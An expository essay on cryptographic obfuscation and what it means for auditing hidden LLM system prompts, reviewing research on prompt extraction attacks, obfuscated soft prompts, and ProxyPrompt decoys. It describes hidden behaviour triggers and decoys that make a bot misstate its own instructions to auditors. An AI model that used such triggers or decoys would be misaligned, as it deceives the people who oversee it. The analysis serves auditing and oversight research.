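In 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for efficient iO for all circuits. Its security depended on multilinear maps, a new kind of algebraic encoding, and cryptographers later broke several versions of these maps. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026) describes the search for iO as a twenty-year project in which researchers designed many protocols around a component that did not yet exist.

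Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that iO for all circuits of polynomial size exists if four problems are hard:

- Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH) concerns groups, which are sets with an operation similar to multiplication. Given *g*, *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*, an attacker shouldn't be able to tell *gᵃᵇ* from a random element. This has to hold in each of two groups linked by a pairing, an operation that combines an element of one with an element of the other.
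- Learning with errors (LWE) gives the attacker many linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small error added. The attacker has to tell them from random ones.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) is similar, but most of the equations are exactly right and a small share contain a random error.
- A local pseudorandom generator stretches *n* random bits into a longer string that looks random, of length *n* to some power above 1. Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of the input bits.

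Cryptographers had studied these problems before, which is why Jain and colleagues call the assumptions "well-founded". The theorem requires a strong form of the assumptions, called subexponential security. This means an attacker must need more than 2 to the power of *n*ᶜ steps to solve the problems, where *n* measures the size of the problem and *c* is some constant above zero, which can be very small.

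These constructions are far too slow to use. Running one of the mainstream protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, according to Vitalik's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026). A newer design, diamond iO, is much faster because it relies on lattice assumptions that cryptographers have tested much less, but it is still too slow to be practical.

A third approach, local mixing, does not rely on any of the problems above. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes how it adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that compute the same function. No proof connects its security to a standard hard problem. Its designers hope to gain confidence in it as designers of hash functions did, through years of attacks and repairs, and to use AI to shorten the process. Earlier attempts to hide keys inside software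 in this way have a poor record.

### Programs that wait for a password

For some narrow classes of programs, cryptographers can achieve full VBB obfuscation. The simplest is the class of point functions. A point function *I*ₚ accepts one input *p* and rejects all others:

*I*ₚ(*x*) = 1 if *x* = *p*, and 0 otherwise.

Goldwasser and Rothblum describe a simple way, proposed by Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, to hide the password *p* in a program that checks it. It uses a public function *H* that behaves as if its outputs were chosen at random. The owner publishes *H*(*p*) and a program that accepts *x* whenever *H*(*x*) = *H*(*p*). Anyone who hasn't already guessed *p* learns nothing useful about it from *H*(*p*). Websites protect stored passwords in a similar way.

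This proof assumes a completely random function, which no short program can be. Two other results don't need one. In 1997 Ran Canetti showed how to obfuscate point functions under a strong variant of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is the *gᵃᵇ* problem above in a single group. In 2005 Hoeteck Wee did it using one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that only rearrange their inputs, provided that reversing them is hard in a very strong sense.

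In 2017 two teams extended these results to a much larger class. Daniel Wichs and Giorgos Zirdelis called its members compute-and-compare programs, and Rishab Goyal, Venkata Koppula and Brent Waters called the technique lockable obfuscation. Such a program contains a function *f*, a target *y* and a message *z*:

*P*(*x*) = *z* if *f*(*x*) = *y*, and "reject" otherwise.

If *f*(*x*) = *x*, the program is a point function with a message attached. But *f* can be any efficient computation, so very many inputs can trigger the program. For example, if *f* returns the last 128 bits of a text, the program releases *z* for every text that ends with a secret code.

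Both teams assumed only that LWE is hard and that the target *y* is hard to guess, even for someone who knows *f*. If both assumptions hold, the scrambled program hides *f*, *y* and *z*, and nobody can efficiently distinguish it from a program that rejects everything, so even someone who holds the code can't tell whether it has a trigger. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some behaviours planted in trained models are undetectable.

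The two programs in the impossibility proof belong to these classes. *C*, which turns *a* into *b*, is a point function with a message. *D*, which runs a program on *a* and compares the result with *b*, is a compute-and-compare program whose target is *b*. Each can be obfuscated on its own, but not when the same person gets both. Anyone who knows *D*'s function *f*, and therefore *a*, can run the obfuscated *C* on *a* to get *b*, so *D*'s target is no longer hard to guess.

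### Secrets that are easy to guess

No obfuscator can stop the holder of a password-checking program from trying passwords. If the password *p* consists of 128 random bits, guessing it is as hopeless as guessing the secrets in the impossibility proof, and would take more than 10²¹ years on average at a billion guesses per second.

If the owner instead picks *p* from a list of 10,000 phrases that the holder has or can reconstruct, the holder can try the whole list in ten seconds, even at only a thousand guesses per second, and will find *p* in five seconds on average. Using longer phrases doesn't help if the list stays the same size. A 40-character phrase may take up 320 bits of memory, but choosing it from 10,000 phrases adds only about 13.3 bits of uncertainty, because 2¹³·³ is roughly 10,000.

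This attack doesn't violate the VBB guarantee, since a person with query access could also try all 10,000 phrases. In practice, though, query access may be limited. A website can lock an account after five wrong passwords, for example, but a person who holds the program can run it as often as they like.

The same weakness affects compute-and-compare programs when *f* has few plausible outputs. If *f* counts the words in a message and the trigger is a count of 212, the holder can find it by sending messages of every length up to a few hundred words.

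### Observers with outside information

People who receive an obfuscated program usually have other information too. In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai argued in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that a useful definition of obfuscation has to allow for this. In their definition, the adversary and the simulator receive the same extra information, and the code must still give the adversary no advantage.

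An attacker may have other information, which may or may not depend on the hidden program. Suppose Alice gives her assistant Bob a scrambled program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him another that decrypts only her messages about recruiting. Both contain her secret key, so the first program might help Bob attack the second. If the second program came from Carol instead and contained Carol's own key, Alice's program would be independent of it.

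Goldwasser and Kalai consider programs that perform a secret computation only for users who supply the solution to a puzzle. For example, a program might take a 3-SAT formula and a proposed solution, and sign the formula with a secret key if the solution is correct. They prove that a broad class of these programs can't be obfuscated when the adversary has outside information, even if that information was fixed before anyone chose the key. The proof needs no assumption about one-way functions. These programs are less contrived than the ones in the original impossibility proof, since they resemble an office that issues certificates to people who can prove who they are.

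For information that depends on the program, they prove that at least one of two classes of programs can't be obfuscated: those with very unpredictable outputs, which include all secure encryption programs, and those that reveal a secret bit to anyone who solves a particular public puzzle. The proof doesn't show which one.

Point functions are easier to protect against an adversary with extra information. Goldwasser and Kalai show that if point functions can be obfuscated at all, they can also be obfuscated when that information is independent of the function. Canetti's method gives some protection even when the information depends on the function, but Wee's probably doesn't.

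### Whether the assumptions survived autumn 2026

Several algorithms from autumn 2026 attack problems close to the ones above. Most are "subexponential", but a subexponential algorithm can still be too slow to break subexponential security. An algorithm that takes 2^(*n*/ln ln *n*) steps is faster than one that takes 2ⁿ, but security requires only that attackers need more than 2^(*n*ᶜ) steps for some *c*, such as one half. For *n* = 1,000,000, the algorithm's exponent is about 381,000, while the exponent in the security requirement is 1,000 when *c* is one half.

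The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis matters for local pseudorandom generators. Each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, so finding a seed that produces a given output is a satisfiability problem with a fixed clause length *k*. Computational Complexity gives OpenAI's running time for such problems as 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n*/√(log *n*))), apart from a polynomial factor, where *O* hides a constant. For large enough *n*, this is faster than trying every seed but slower than 2^(*n*ᶜ) for every *c* below 1. It therefore doesn't refute the generator assumption in the form that Jain and colleagues need.

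LWE faces a similar attack. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for certain error and modulus sizes that takes 2^(*n*/ln ln *n*) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This is again too slow to break subexponential security.

Anthropic's lattice attack, released in November, is much faster on paper, taking *n*^(*O*(log *n*)) steps in the simplest cases. But it needs a quantum computer, and it works on versions of LWE whose equations have extra algebraic structure. Jain and colleagues assume plain LWE, as do the 2017 results on compute-and-compare programs. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for them. CIRG also mentions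 slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that use the 3-SAT result and need no quantum computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, derives one such attack for small errors but does not claim it is practical.

The assumptions about groups are harder to assess. Cryptographers often build such groups from elliptic curves, and anyone who could recover *a* from *gᵃ* could immediately solve the *gᵃᵇ* problem. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum used the 3-SAT result to recover *a* for curves over a *b*-bit prime field in 2^(*O*(*b*/(log *b*)^(1/4))) steps. The best general methods had needed exponential time, or about 2¹²⁸ operations for the widely used curve P-256. The new algorithm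 is also too slow to break subexponential security, and the Bochum team gives no operation count for P-256.

A stronger attack may exist that isn't public. In early December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that they found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they had not said which algorithms were affected as of 6 December, according to *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026). If the attack makes only 256-bit curves unsafe, designers can use larger groups. But a polynomial-time attack on all groups with pairings would refute SXDH,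 so Jain and colleagues' proof would no longer show that iO exists.

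## What the impossibility theorem implies for an auditor

Barak and colleagues' theorem does not imply that anyone who obtains an obfuscated prompt can find out what instructions it contains, or that hidden instructions are impossible to audit. An auditor might infer the first from the impossibility of perfect hiding, and an operator might claim the second to argue that handing over the prompt would be pointless.

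Both arguments treat a prompt as a program. The comparison is imperfect because a prompt is text that a trained model interprets, but the theorem applies only if we treat it as a program. For a system prompt *s*, let *P*ₛ be the program that takes a user's message *u* and returns the reply *M*(*s*, *u*). With the model's random choices fixed, the same message always gets the same reply. An auditor with inspection access has working code for *P*ₛ, while an auditor with query access can only send it messages.

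### Why the theorem doesn't guarantee a successful audit

The impossibility theorem shows that every obfuscation method fails to hide at least one program, but it doesn't show that every program leaks. Barak and colleagues proved it by building particular programs, and an operator's support bot may be nothing like them.

A hidden system prompt could contain a trigger of the kind that compute-and-compare obfuscation hides, such as a random 128-bit code at the end of a message. An operator could use such a trigger to switch the bot's behaviour on command, but not to handle customers who mention a lawyer.

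If the program does belong to the unobfuscatable family, the auditor can recover its original code, which consists of random strings, a key and the instructions that use them. The auditor won't find the answer to a question about regulators in that code unless the program's designer put it there.

A designer could attach a useful secret to the one that leaks, as Barak and colleagues do in their unobfuscatable signature scheme. With each signature, the program also outputs the XOR of the signing key and the secret string that leaks, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. If the key is 1011 and the secret string is 0110, the program outputs 1101. To someone with only query access, 0110 looks random, so 1101 reveals nothing about the key. Someone with any working code can recover 0110, combine it with 1101 and get 1011. An operator could attach the text of its instructions to a bot in the same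 way, so that everyone who held the code could read them, but an operator who wanted that could just hand over the text.

The auditor also has to know that the program belongs to the family. Suppose an operator modifies a member of the family so that it behaves differently on a single input. The recovery procedure runs the program on comparatively few inputs, so it would almost certainly miss that one and return the code of the unmodified member. With 128-bit inputs, finding the difference by testing both programs would be as hopeless as guessing the secrets in the impossibility proof.

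### Why the theorem doesn't rule out an audit

The operator's argument gets the theorem backwards. The theorem is mildly good news for auditors, because people use obfuscators to hide things, and Barak and colleagues proved that every obfuscator sometimes fails to hide them. In the 2012 journal version, they write that the virtual black-box approach to general-purpose obfuscation "is inherently flawed".

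Other results, including those on compute-and-compare programs and indistinguishability obfuscation, limit what an inspector can learn, but each holds only under its own conditions. An operator who claims that an obfuscated prompt reveals nothing can't rely on the impossibility theorem and would have to show that the relevant conditions hold, for example that the trigger is hard to guess or that the obfuscator meets the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation.

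The theorem supports the narrower claim that, for some programs, an auditor can learn more from the code than from any practical number of queries. So an operator can't refuse inspection access on the general ground that the auditor could learn just as much from a chat window.

For a particular product, though, the operator might be right that inspection is redundant. If a help desk consists of 40 buttons, each with a fixed answer, then 40 queries reveal everything it does, and the code adds nothing about its behaviour. A chatbot that accepts free text has far too many possible inputs to test this way, so its operator would need some other reason to call inspection redundant. But the auditor can't cite the theorem as evidence that this particular chatbot's code contains anything worth finding.

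### Actual and virtual black boxes

A virtual black box is a program whose code reveals no more than its answers would, even to people who have the code. A chatbot on the operator's server is an actual black box, because users receive only its replies, never the code or the prompt. The operator needs no obfuscator for this, so it loses nothing if a perfect obfuscator can't exist.

The theorem therefore has no bearing on how much an auditor can learn about a deployed bot by querying it. Barak and colleagues used someone with query access merely as the standard of comparison, and didn't show how well that person does with an ordinary program.

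Users have extracted thousands of system prompts through chat windows. These leaks happen because, for some message *u*, the model replies with its own instructions, so that *P*ₛ(*u*) = *s*. The prompt is then part of the program's input-output behaviour. The leaks are unrelated to the theorem, because even a perfect VBB obfuscator would have to preserve that reply.

A live service also gives an auditor weaker evidence than the black box in the definition, where every query goes to the same program. An operator can change the prompt between queries, limit the number of messages, or recognise the auditor's account and give it a different prompt. Having the code rather than only a chat window therefore helps an auditor even more than the theorem suggests.

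### Rice's theorem

An operator who wants a theorem that limits inspectors might turn to an older one, which Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on the function a program computes. For example, whether a chatbot ever names a data protection authority is a semantic property, but whether its code contains the word *regulator* is not, and a text search can settle that. As Chapman and Williams (2021) explain in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Rice showed that every non-trivial semantic property of Turing machines (one that some machines have and others lack) is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every machine.

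The proof uses the fact that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a procedure could decide, for any chatbot, whether it ever names a regulator. Take an arbitrary program *H* and write a chatbot that first runs *H* to the end and then names the Irish Data Protection Commission, whatever the user asked. This chatbot names a regulator if *H* stops and never answers if *H* runs forever. The procedure would therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other non-trivial semantic property.

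Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, mention a popular interpretation of Rice's theorem, that all anyone can do with a program is run it. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) applies a similar view to neural networks, saying that programmers knew how most well-designed programs worked, but people can mostly only look at a neural network's inputs and outputs. Barak and colleagues call the claim that running a program is all one can usefully do with it "highly speculative", and their theorem is a counterexample.

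Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, it doesn't prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. The help desk with 40 buttons is an easy case. The theorem also concerns programs with no limit on their input length or running time. A deployed bot limits the length of messages and replies, so an auditor could in principle try every message, though the time this would take is a problem.

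### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Barak and colleagues looked for a version of Rice's theorem that accounts for running time. They asked which semantic properties an efficient procedure can decide for circuits, which have a fixed input length.

Some are easy. To find out whether a circuit outputs 0 when every input bit is 0, run it once. This is a non-trivial semantic property, so simply replacing "undecidable" with "hard to decide" in Rice's theorem doesn't work. But a person with query access could run the same test, so having the code is no advantage. Barak and colleagues therefore proposed this conjecture:

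*If an efficient procedure can decide a semantic property from a circuit's code, then an efficient procedure can also decide it from queries and the circuit's size.*

Both procedures may be randomized, but each must be correct with probability above two thirds on every circuit. If the conjecture, now called the Black-Box Hypothesis, is true, inspection access gives an auditor no fundamental advantage on any behavioural question that an efficient, general method can answer.

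Barak and colleagues also considered a version of the claim for promise problems, in which the inspector knows in advance that the circuit belongs to a certain set and may give any answer for circuits outside it. They proved that this version is false if one-way functions exist. Their set contains every circuit that computes the same function as some member of the unobfuscatable family, and the question is whether the first bit of that member's secret is 1. An inspector can recover the original code and read off the bit, but a person with only query access can do little better than guess.

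This doesn't refute the main hypothesis, which requires the procedure to be right about all circuits. Without the promise, the inspector would first have to determine whether an unfamiliar circuit matches a member of the family on every input, and a single input where they differ would change the answer. An auditor who can't be sure where a program came from has the same difficulty.

The main version of the Black-Box Hypothesis seems to be still open. Chapman and Williams called it "a major open problem" in 2021. A proof would also show that P differs from NP. Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on any input. With queries alone, this takes about 2ⁿ attempts for *n* input bits, because a circuit that outputs 1 on a single random input looks just like one that never does until that input is tried. If P equalled NP, a computer could solve the problem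 quickly from the code, so code would have a large advantage over queries and the hypothesis would be false. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, so nobody had proved the hypothesis either.

To establish by querying alone that a bot never gives a forbidden answer, an auditor may have to try every possible input. At a thousand queries per second, this takes about 17 minutes for 20-bit inputs and about 35 years for 40-bit inputs. Having readable code doesn't make the general problem easy. In circuit satisfiability, the whole circuit is visible, but no known efficient method always works.

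Disproving the hypothesis looks difficult too. Impagliazzo and colleagues studied properties whose answer can change when a function's output changes on one input. "Does it ever output 1?" is an extreme case, because if a function always outputs 0, changing any one of its 2ⁿ outputs to 1 changes the answer to yes. Someone with query access has to check a large share of these sensitive inputs, so such properties are natural candidates for a counterexample.

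They then showed that a counterexample of this type would give a way to solve circuit satisfiability much faster than trying every input. Suppose an inspector could efficiently decide such a property from code, and that the property has exponentially many sensitive inputs at some function *f* with a small circuit. To test whether another circuit *C* ever outputs 1, we first modify *C* so that it outputs 1 on at most one input, and move that input to a random position. We then combine the modified *C* with the circuit for *f*, flipping *f*'s output wherever the modified *C* outputs 1. If *C* never outputs 1, *f* is unchanged. Otherwise *f* changes on one input, and if that input is sensitive, the inspector's answer changes too. The method needs some further work to raise its chance of success.

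This evidence was stronger in 2017, because such a fast method would also have refuted a form of the exponential time hypothesis, which has since been refuted anyway. But OpenAI's algorithm works on formulas, and its running time depends on the number of variables. The standard translation from a circuit to a formula adds a variable for every gate, so a circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates becomes a formula with about 10,100 variables. The algorithm would need an enormous saving on those variables to beat trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Computational Complexity gives a similar reason why the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem. A counterexample of the kind Impagliazzo and colleagues describe would therefore still be a major discovery. The hypothesis is also absent from the 40 theoretical computer science topics in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results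 OpenAI's model produced by early October.

Chapman and Williams did prove the hypothesis for very weak inspectors, ones that are themselves circuits with a fixed number of layers. Such an inspector can't even compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, unless it is enormous. If it could decide some non-trivial semantic property that a circuit *K* has and the always-0 circuit lacks, it could also compute parity. For any string *y*, one can write a circuit that behaves like *K* if *y* has an odd number of 1s and outputs 0 otherwise, and the inspector's verdict on that circuit would give the parity of *y*. These inspectors therefore can't learn anything about a circuit's behaviour from its code beyond the number of inputs. Any laptop can compute parity, so the result doesn't limit real auditors.

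Even a proof of the full hypothesis would matter less to an auditor than to a complexity theorist, because the hypothesis concerns methods that work on every circuit. An auditor has one bot to check, may know how its developers built it, and can use a method that sometimes returns "don't know". The hypothesis also covers only semantic properties, which depend on a circuit's behaviour, and a regulator may care about other properties too.

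### Behaviour and stated reasons

Suppose again that a system prompt says not to name a regulator, and that version *s*₁ ends "because we do not give legal advice" while version *s*₂ ends "because complaints are expensive for us". If *M*(*s*₁, *u*) = *M*(*s*₂, *u*) for every message *u*, an auditor with query access can't learn from any number of replies which reason the prompt gives. This argument requires no assumptions about cryptography or computing power.

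Now suppose a rule requires the bot to name the data protection authority whenever a user asks where to complain. Both prompts break the rule on the same messages. If the operator replaces *s*₁ with an obfuscated prompt *s*′ that preserves its function exactly, *s*′ breaks the rule on those messages too. Obfuscation therefore can't remove a behavioural violation, but it can make one harder to find. Someone who reads *s*₁ knows at once what to ask the bot, while someone who sees only *s*′ has to think of the question independently.

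The guarantee is weaker when *s*′ only approximately matches the original's behavior. If the two prompts produce the same reply to 99.9% of messages and the original breaks the rule on one message in 5,000, the 0.1% with different replies could include all of the original's violations. It could also include new ones. An auditor should therefore test the obfuscated prompt itself, even if the operator also supplies a readable version.

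Stated reasons, by contrast, can be hidden. Suppose the operator pads *s*₁ and *s*₂ to equal length and applies an indistinguishability obfuscator with error α. An efficient auditor who starts with even odds then identifies the right prompt with probability at most ½ + α/2, which is 50.00005% when α is one in a million.

Operators don't need cryptography to hide the reason for an instruction. They can delete it, leaving a readable prompt that forbids naming a regulator but gives no reason. The absence of a bad reason from a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the operator didn't have one. An auditor who needs to establish a motive would do better to ask for earlier drafts and internal messages about the instruction.

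The reasons can be harder to hide if they affect any reply. Suppose a user asks the bot why it won't name a regulator, and it repeats the explanation in its prompt. Then *s*₁ and *s*₂ compute different functions, and indistinguishability obfuscation no longer guarantees that they look alike. The auditor could also learn the reason by asking.

Regulators can enforce a rule about what the bot says, such as "the bot must name the authority when a user asks where to complain", even if the operator obfuscates the prompt, because a single bad reply proves a breach. To enforce a rule about the prompt's purpose, such as "the prompt must not discourage complaints in order to save money", they need a readable prompt and probably the operator's internal records.

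### What each kind of access can settle

The table below applies when a prompt behaves like a program, obfuscation preserves the prompt's function exactly, and there are too many possible messages to try them all.

| Access | Showing that a violation occurs | Showing that no violation occurs | Finding the reason stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Possible in some cases. One bad reply is proof, but testers may never hit a rare trigger. | Ruled out in general, because an untested message could still cause a violation. | Ruled out if prompts with different reasons give identical replies. |
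| Inspection access to an obfuscated prompt | Possible in some cases. The auditor can run the same tests, and the code sometimes reveals more. | Possible in some cases. Ruled out if the program may contain a well-hidden trigger that is hard to guess. | Ruled out if the prompts behave identically and the method achieves indistinguishability obfuscation. Possible in some cases with weaker methods. |
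| Inspection access to a readable prompt | Possible in some cases. The text suggests what to test, and one bad reply is proof. | Possible in some cases. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every program. | Provable by reading the prompt, if it is the one in use. |

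## How system prompts are obfuscated in practice, and how well it works

Operators often tell the model not to reveal its system prompt, but this rarely works. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent extraction queries to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and got system prompt text from 1,064 of them. About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction to keep the prompt secret.

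The methods published so far for obfuscating a system prompt search for a substitute that makes the model reply in much the same way to a limited set of sample messages. They don't preserve the prompt's function exactly. None of them has a security proof, so the evidence that a substitute hides the original comes from failed attempts to recover it.

### Searching for a substitute prompt

Pape and colleagues begin with a random prompt and adjust it until the model's replies to sample questions resemble the replies it gave under the original. In symbols, they look for the prompt *s*′ that minimises

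Σ ℓ(*s*, *s*′, *u*), summed over the sample questions *u*,

where ℓ, the loss, measures how much the replies under *s* and *s*′ differ.

The original prompt affects this search only through the replies. Suppose the prompt forbids naming a regulator "because complaints are expensive for us", and the reason doesn't change any sampled reply or its probability. Then the search can't carry the reason over into *s*′, and even an auditor who decoded *s*′ perfectly wouldn't find it.

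For each token of a reply, the loss adds two quantities. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability the model gives token *x* under the original prompt, and *q*(*x*) its probability under the substitute.

- Cross-entropy is −ln *q*(*y*), where *y* is the token that the model actually produced under the original prompt. It is small when the substitute makes that token likely.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), summed over all tokens. It is zero only when *p* and *q* are identical.

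Take an original prompt that asks for a pirate accent, and the question "Why is Scotland part of England?" Suppose that under this prompt the model starts its reply with "Arrr" with probability 0.8 and with "Scotland" with probability 0.2, and that the recorded reply started with "Arrr". The loss then depends on how likely the substitute makes "Arrr":

| Probability of "Arrr" under the substitute | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Sum |
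|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Cross-entropy alone would push the probability towards 1. KL divergence penalises that because the original prompt sometimes produces "Scotland". In this example, the sum of the two is lowest at 0.90, above the true value of 0.80, so the search mildly favours whichever reply the original prompt happened to give.

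Pape and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They used 800 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that tests whether models answer truthfully, with 640 for the search and 160 for testing. The search compared only the first 15 tokens of each reply, in three windows of five tokens with up to ten rounds of adjustment each. Their prompts were short and described a task, such as answering questions, a style, or both. The seven styles included a pirate accent, a stutter and David Attenborough narrating a documentary.

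### Why obfuscated hard prompts leak

When the substitute is a hard prompt, the search has to replace whole tokens because it can't change a token slightly. Pape and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm other researchers had devised to attack safety-trained models. The algorithm estimates which replacements would lower the loss, tries a batch of them and keeps the best one.

The substitute prompts were mostly gibberish, with a few words that hinted at the original. The substitute for "Reply with a pirate accent" contained "Speak pirate tone", and the one for "Answer like a robot" contained "Use robotic behavior". Pape and colleagues also measured how close the substitutes were in meaning to the original style prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the substitutes scored 0.49 and random tokens scored 0.11.

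To remove the telltale words, the researchers added a loss term that rewarded unreadable text. This made the prompts harder to read, but the replies matched the original less well. They concluded that this is an inherent limit of working with tokens, because the prompt still has to convey the required behaviour. A model that learned about pirates from ordinary text responds most reliably to words like "pirate".

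A soft prompt avoids this constraint. Its vectors don't have to match words, so the search can use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each number of the prompt would affect the loss, then adjusts every number slightly to lower the loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, ten vectors contain 40,960 numbers.

### How closely the replies match

For each test question, Pape and colleagues generated five replies under the original prompt and five under the substitute, then compared every pair using eight similarity measures. Four of these measure shared words and phrases, two compare characters and two compare meaning. They also scored replies generated with the hidden instructions left blank, and replies from a second run of the original prompt. The table gives four of the measures on TruthfulQA for prompts that contain both a task and a style.

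| Measure | Blank prompt | Obfuscated hard prompt | Obfuscated soft prompt | Original prompt, run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences, out of 100) | 18.07 | 33.00 | 40.32 | 37.06 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| CharacTER (character edits needed, lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity (meaning) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

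The soft prompt worked well by these measures. It also did well at summarising news articles, with a BLEU score of 46.57, compared with 42.39 for the original prompt and 13.79 for a blank one. Pape and colleagues got similar results when they obfuscated a leaked prompt from a custom anime-girlfriend chatbot. Obfuscating a soft prompt takes about four hours on one graphics processor.

The soft prompt matches the original better than the original matches itself, which looks odd. Pape and colleagues suggest that this may be chance, or that soft prompts may produce more consistent replies. Their scoring also favours the soft prompt, because they measured its performance on the test questions throughout the search and reported the best values, an advantage the original did not have. They chose the best value for each measure separately, so the numbers in one column may belong to different versions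 of the soft prompt.

A less faithful substitute can score higher if its replies are more consistent. Suppose the original produces reply A 60% of the time and reply B 40% of the time. Two runs of the original agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A substitute that always produced A would agree with the original 60% of the time, even though it would never produce reply B, which could be the one that matters to an auditor.

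### Attempts to recover the original

Pape and colleagues tried to extract the hidden instructions with 105 queries written by other researchers. Against the readable pirate prompts, an average of 15.5 queries extracted every sentence word for word, and 27.25 recovered at least 90% of the tokens. Against the obfuscated soft prompts, no query did either. When they lowered the token threshold to 50%, they got one hit, a false alarm caused by the word "poetic".

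The attacker then received the soft prompt and the model. The simplest attack replaces each vector with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary table and reads the resulting words. This revealed almost nothing, because most vectors still mapped to the random tokens the search had started from, with an occasional word such as "summary".

A stronger attack reverses the obfuscation search, looking for a hard prompt that gives the same replies as the soft prompt and favoring readable text. For one pirate prompt it found a string ending in "Write English in pirate accents", and for another prompt, "Strict southern accent please". The rest of the recovered text was nonsense, and the attack did not recover the task instructions. Someone who had never seen the original would have trouble telling the real fragments from the accidental ones.

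Pape and colleagues call this attack "very unrealistic" because a thief would need both the model and the exact soft prompt. An auditor with inspection access has both. The auditor's job is also easier, since a fragment such as "pirate accent" is enough to suggest what to test, even if it is useless for copying the product.

Pape and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute prompt their search finds may still contain meaningful information. They also warn that people could use the method to conceal fraud or manipulation, and they urge developers who use it to tell auditors "when appropriate".

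### Adding a decoy

Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, search for a soft prompt in a similar way but add a second goal. Pape and colleagues only ask the substitute to produce the right replies to ordinary questions. The ProxyPrompt search also asks the model for its instructions and adjusts the soft prompt until the model answers with a decoy chosen by the operator. The loss is

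average of *L*(reply under *s*, reply under *s*′) + *L*(answer about the instructions, decoy),

where *L* is cross-entropy. During the search, Zhuang and colleagues append a sentence telling the model to repeat its instructions when asked, because it might otherwise carry out those instructions instead of repeating them. They remove that sentence before deployment. Their usual decoy was "Stop stealing the prompts!"

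The method was tested with 88 prompts on each of three models with 3.8, 8 and 70 billion parameters, 264 combinations in all, and each combination received 193 extraction queries. The prompt leaked in 14 combinations, so the method protected 94.70%. Removing the decoy term makes the method similar to that of Pape and colleagues. In that version, the prompt leaked in 50 combinations and protection fell to 81.06%. A filter that blocks replies containing five consecutive tokens from the prompt protected 42.80%.

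The 50 leaks are consistent with Pape and colleagues finding none, because the two tests counted leaks differently. Zhuang and colleagues counted a leak if any extracted sentence had the same meaning as a sentence in the prompt, whereas Pape and colleagues mainly looked for matching words. Under a word-matching test with a 90% threshold, the version without the decoy had no leaks. The kind of prompt mattered too. None of the prompts that described a role leaked. Most of the 50 leaks came from prompts for classifying text, as did all 14 leaks with the decoy. Those 14 revealed the general purpose of the prompt but no detailed instructions.

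On the five main tasks, the protected models performed at 93% to 101% of their original level. The method replaced one 834-token prompt for solving mathematics problems with 16 vectors.

Unlike ordinary obfuscation, a decoy can give auditors a false answer, because a bot's description of its instructions may be one that the operator trained the soft prompt to produce. Zhuang and colleagues' decoys were easy to recognise, but an operator could try using a believable, harmless prompt as the decoy. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a bot's account of its own instructions as evidence of what they are.

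Zhuang and colleagues assume that attackers have neither the model's weights nor its embeddings. They checked that the vectors lie far from any word in the vocabulary, with a similarity of only 0.11 or 0.12 to the nearest one, but they didn't try to recover a prompt by running the search in reverse. An auditor with inspection access can therefore learn little from their results about what such an attempt would find. They acknowledge that the search uses one very simple extraction request and depends on sample questions that represent normal use. They also warn that operators could use ProxyPrompt to hide harmful behaviour from oversight.

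### Filtering the replies instead

An operator can also leave the prompt readable and check each reply before the user receives it. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, do this with a statistical test. For a reply with tokens *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, they calculate the average of

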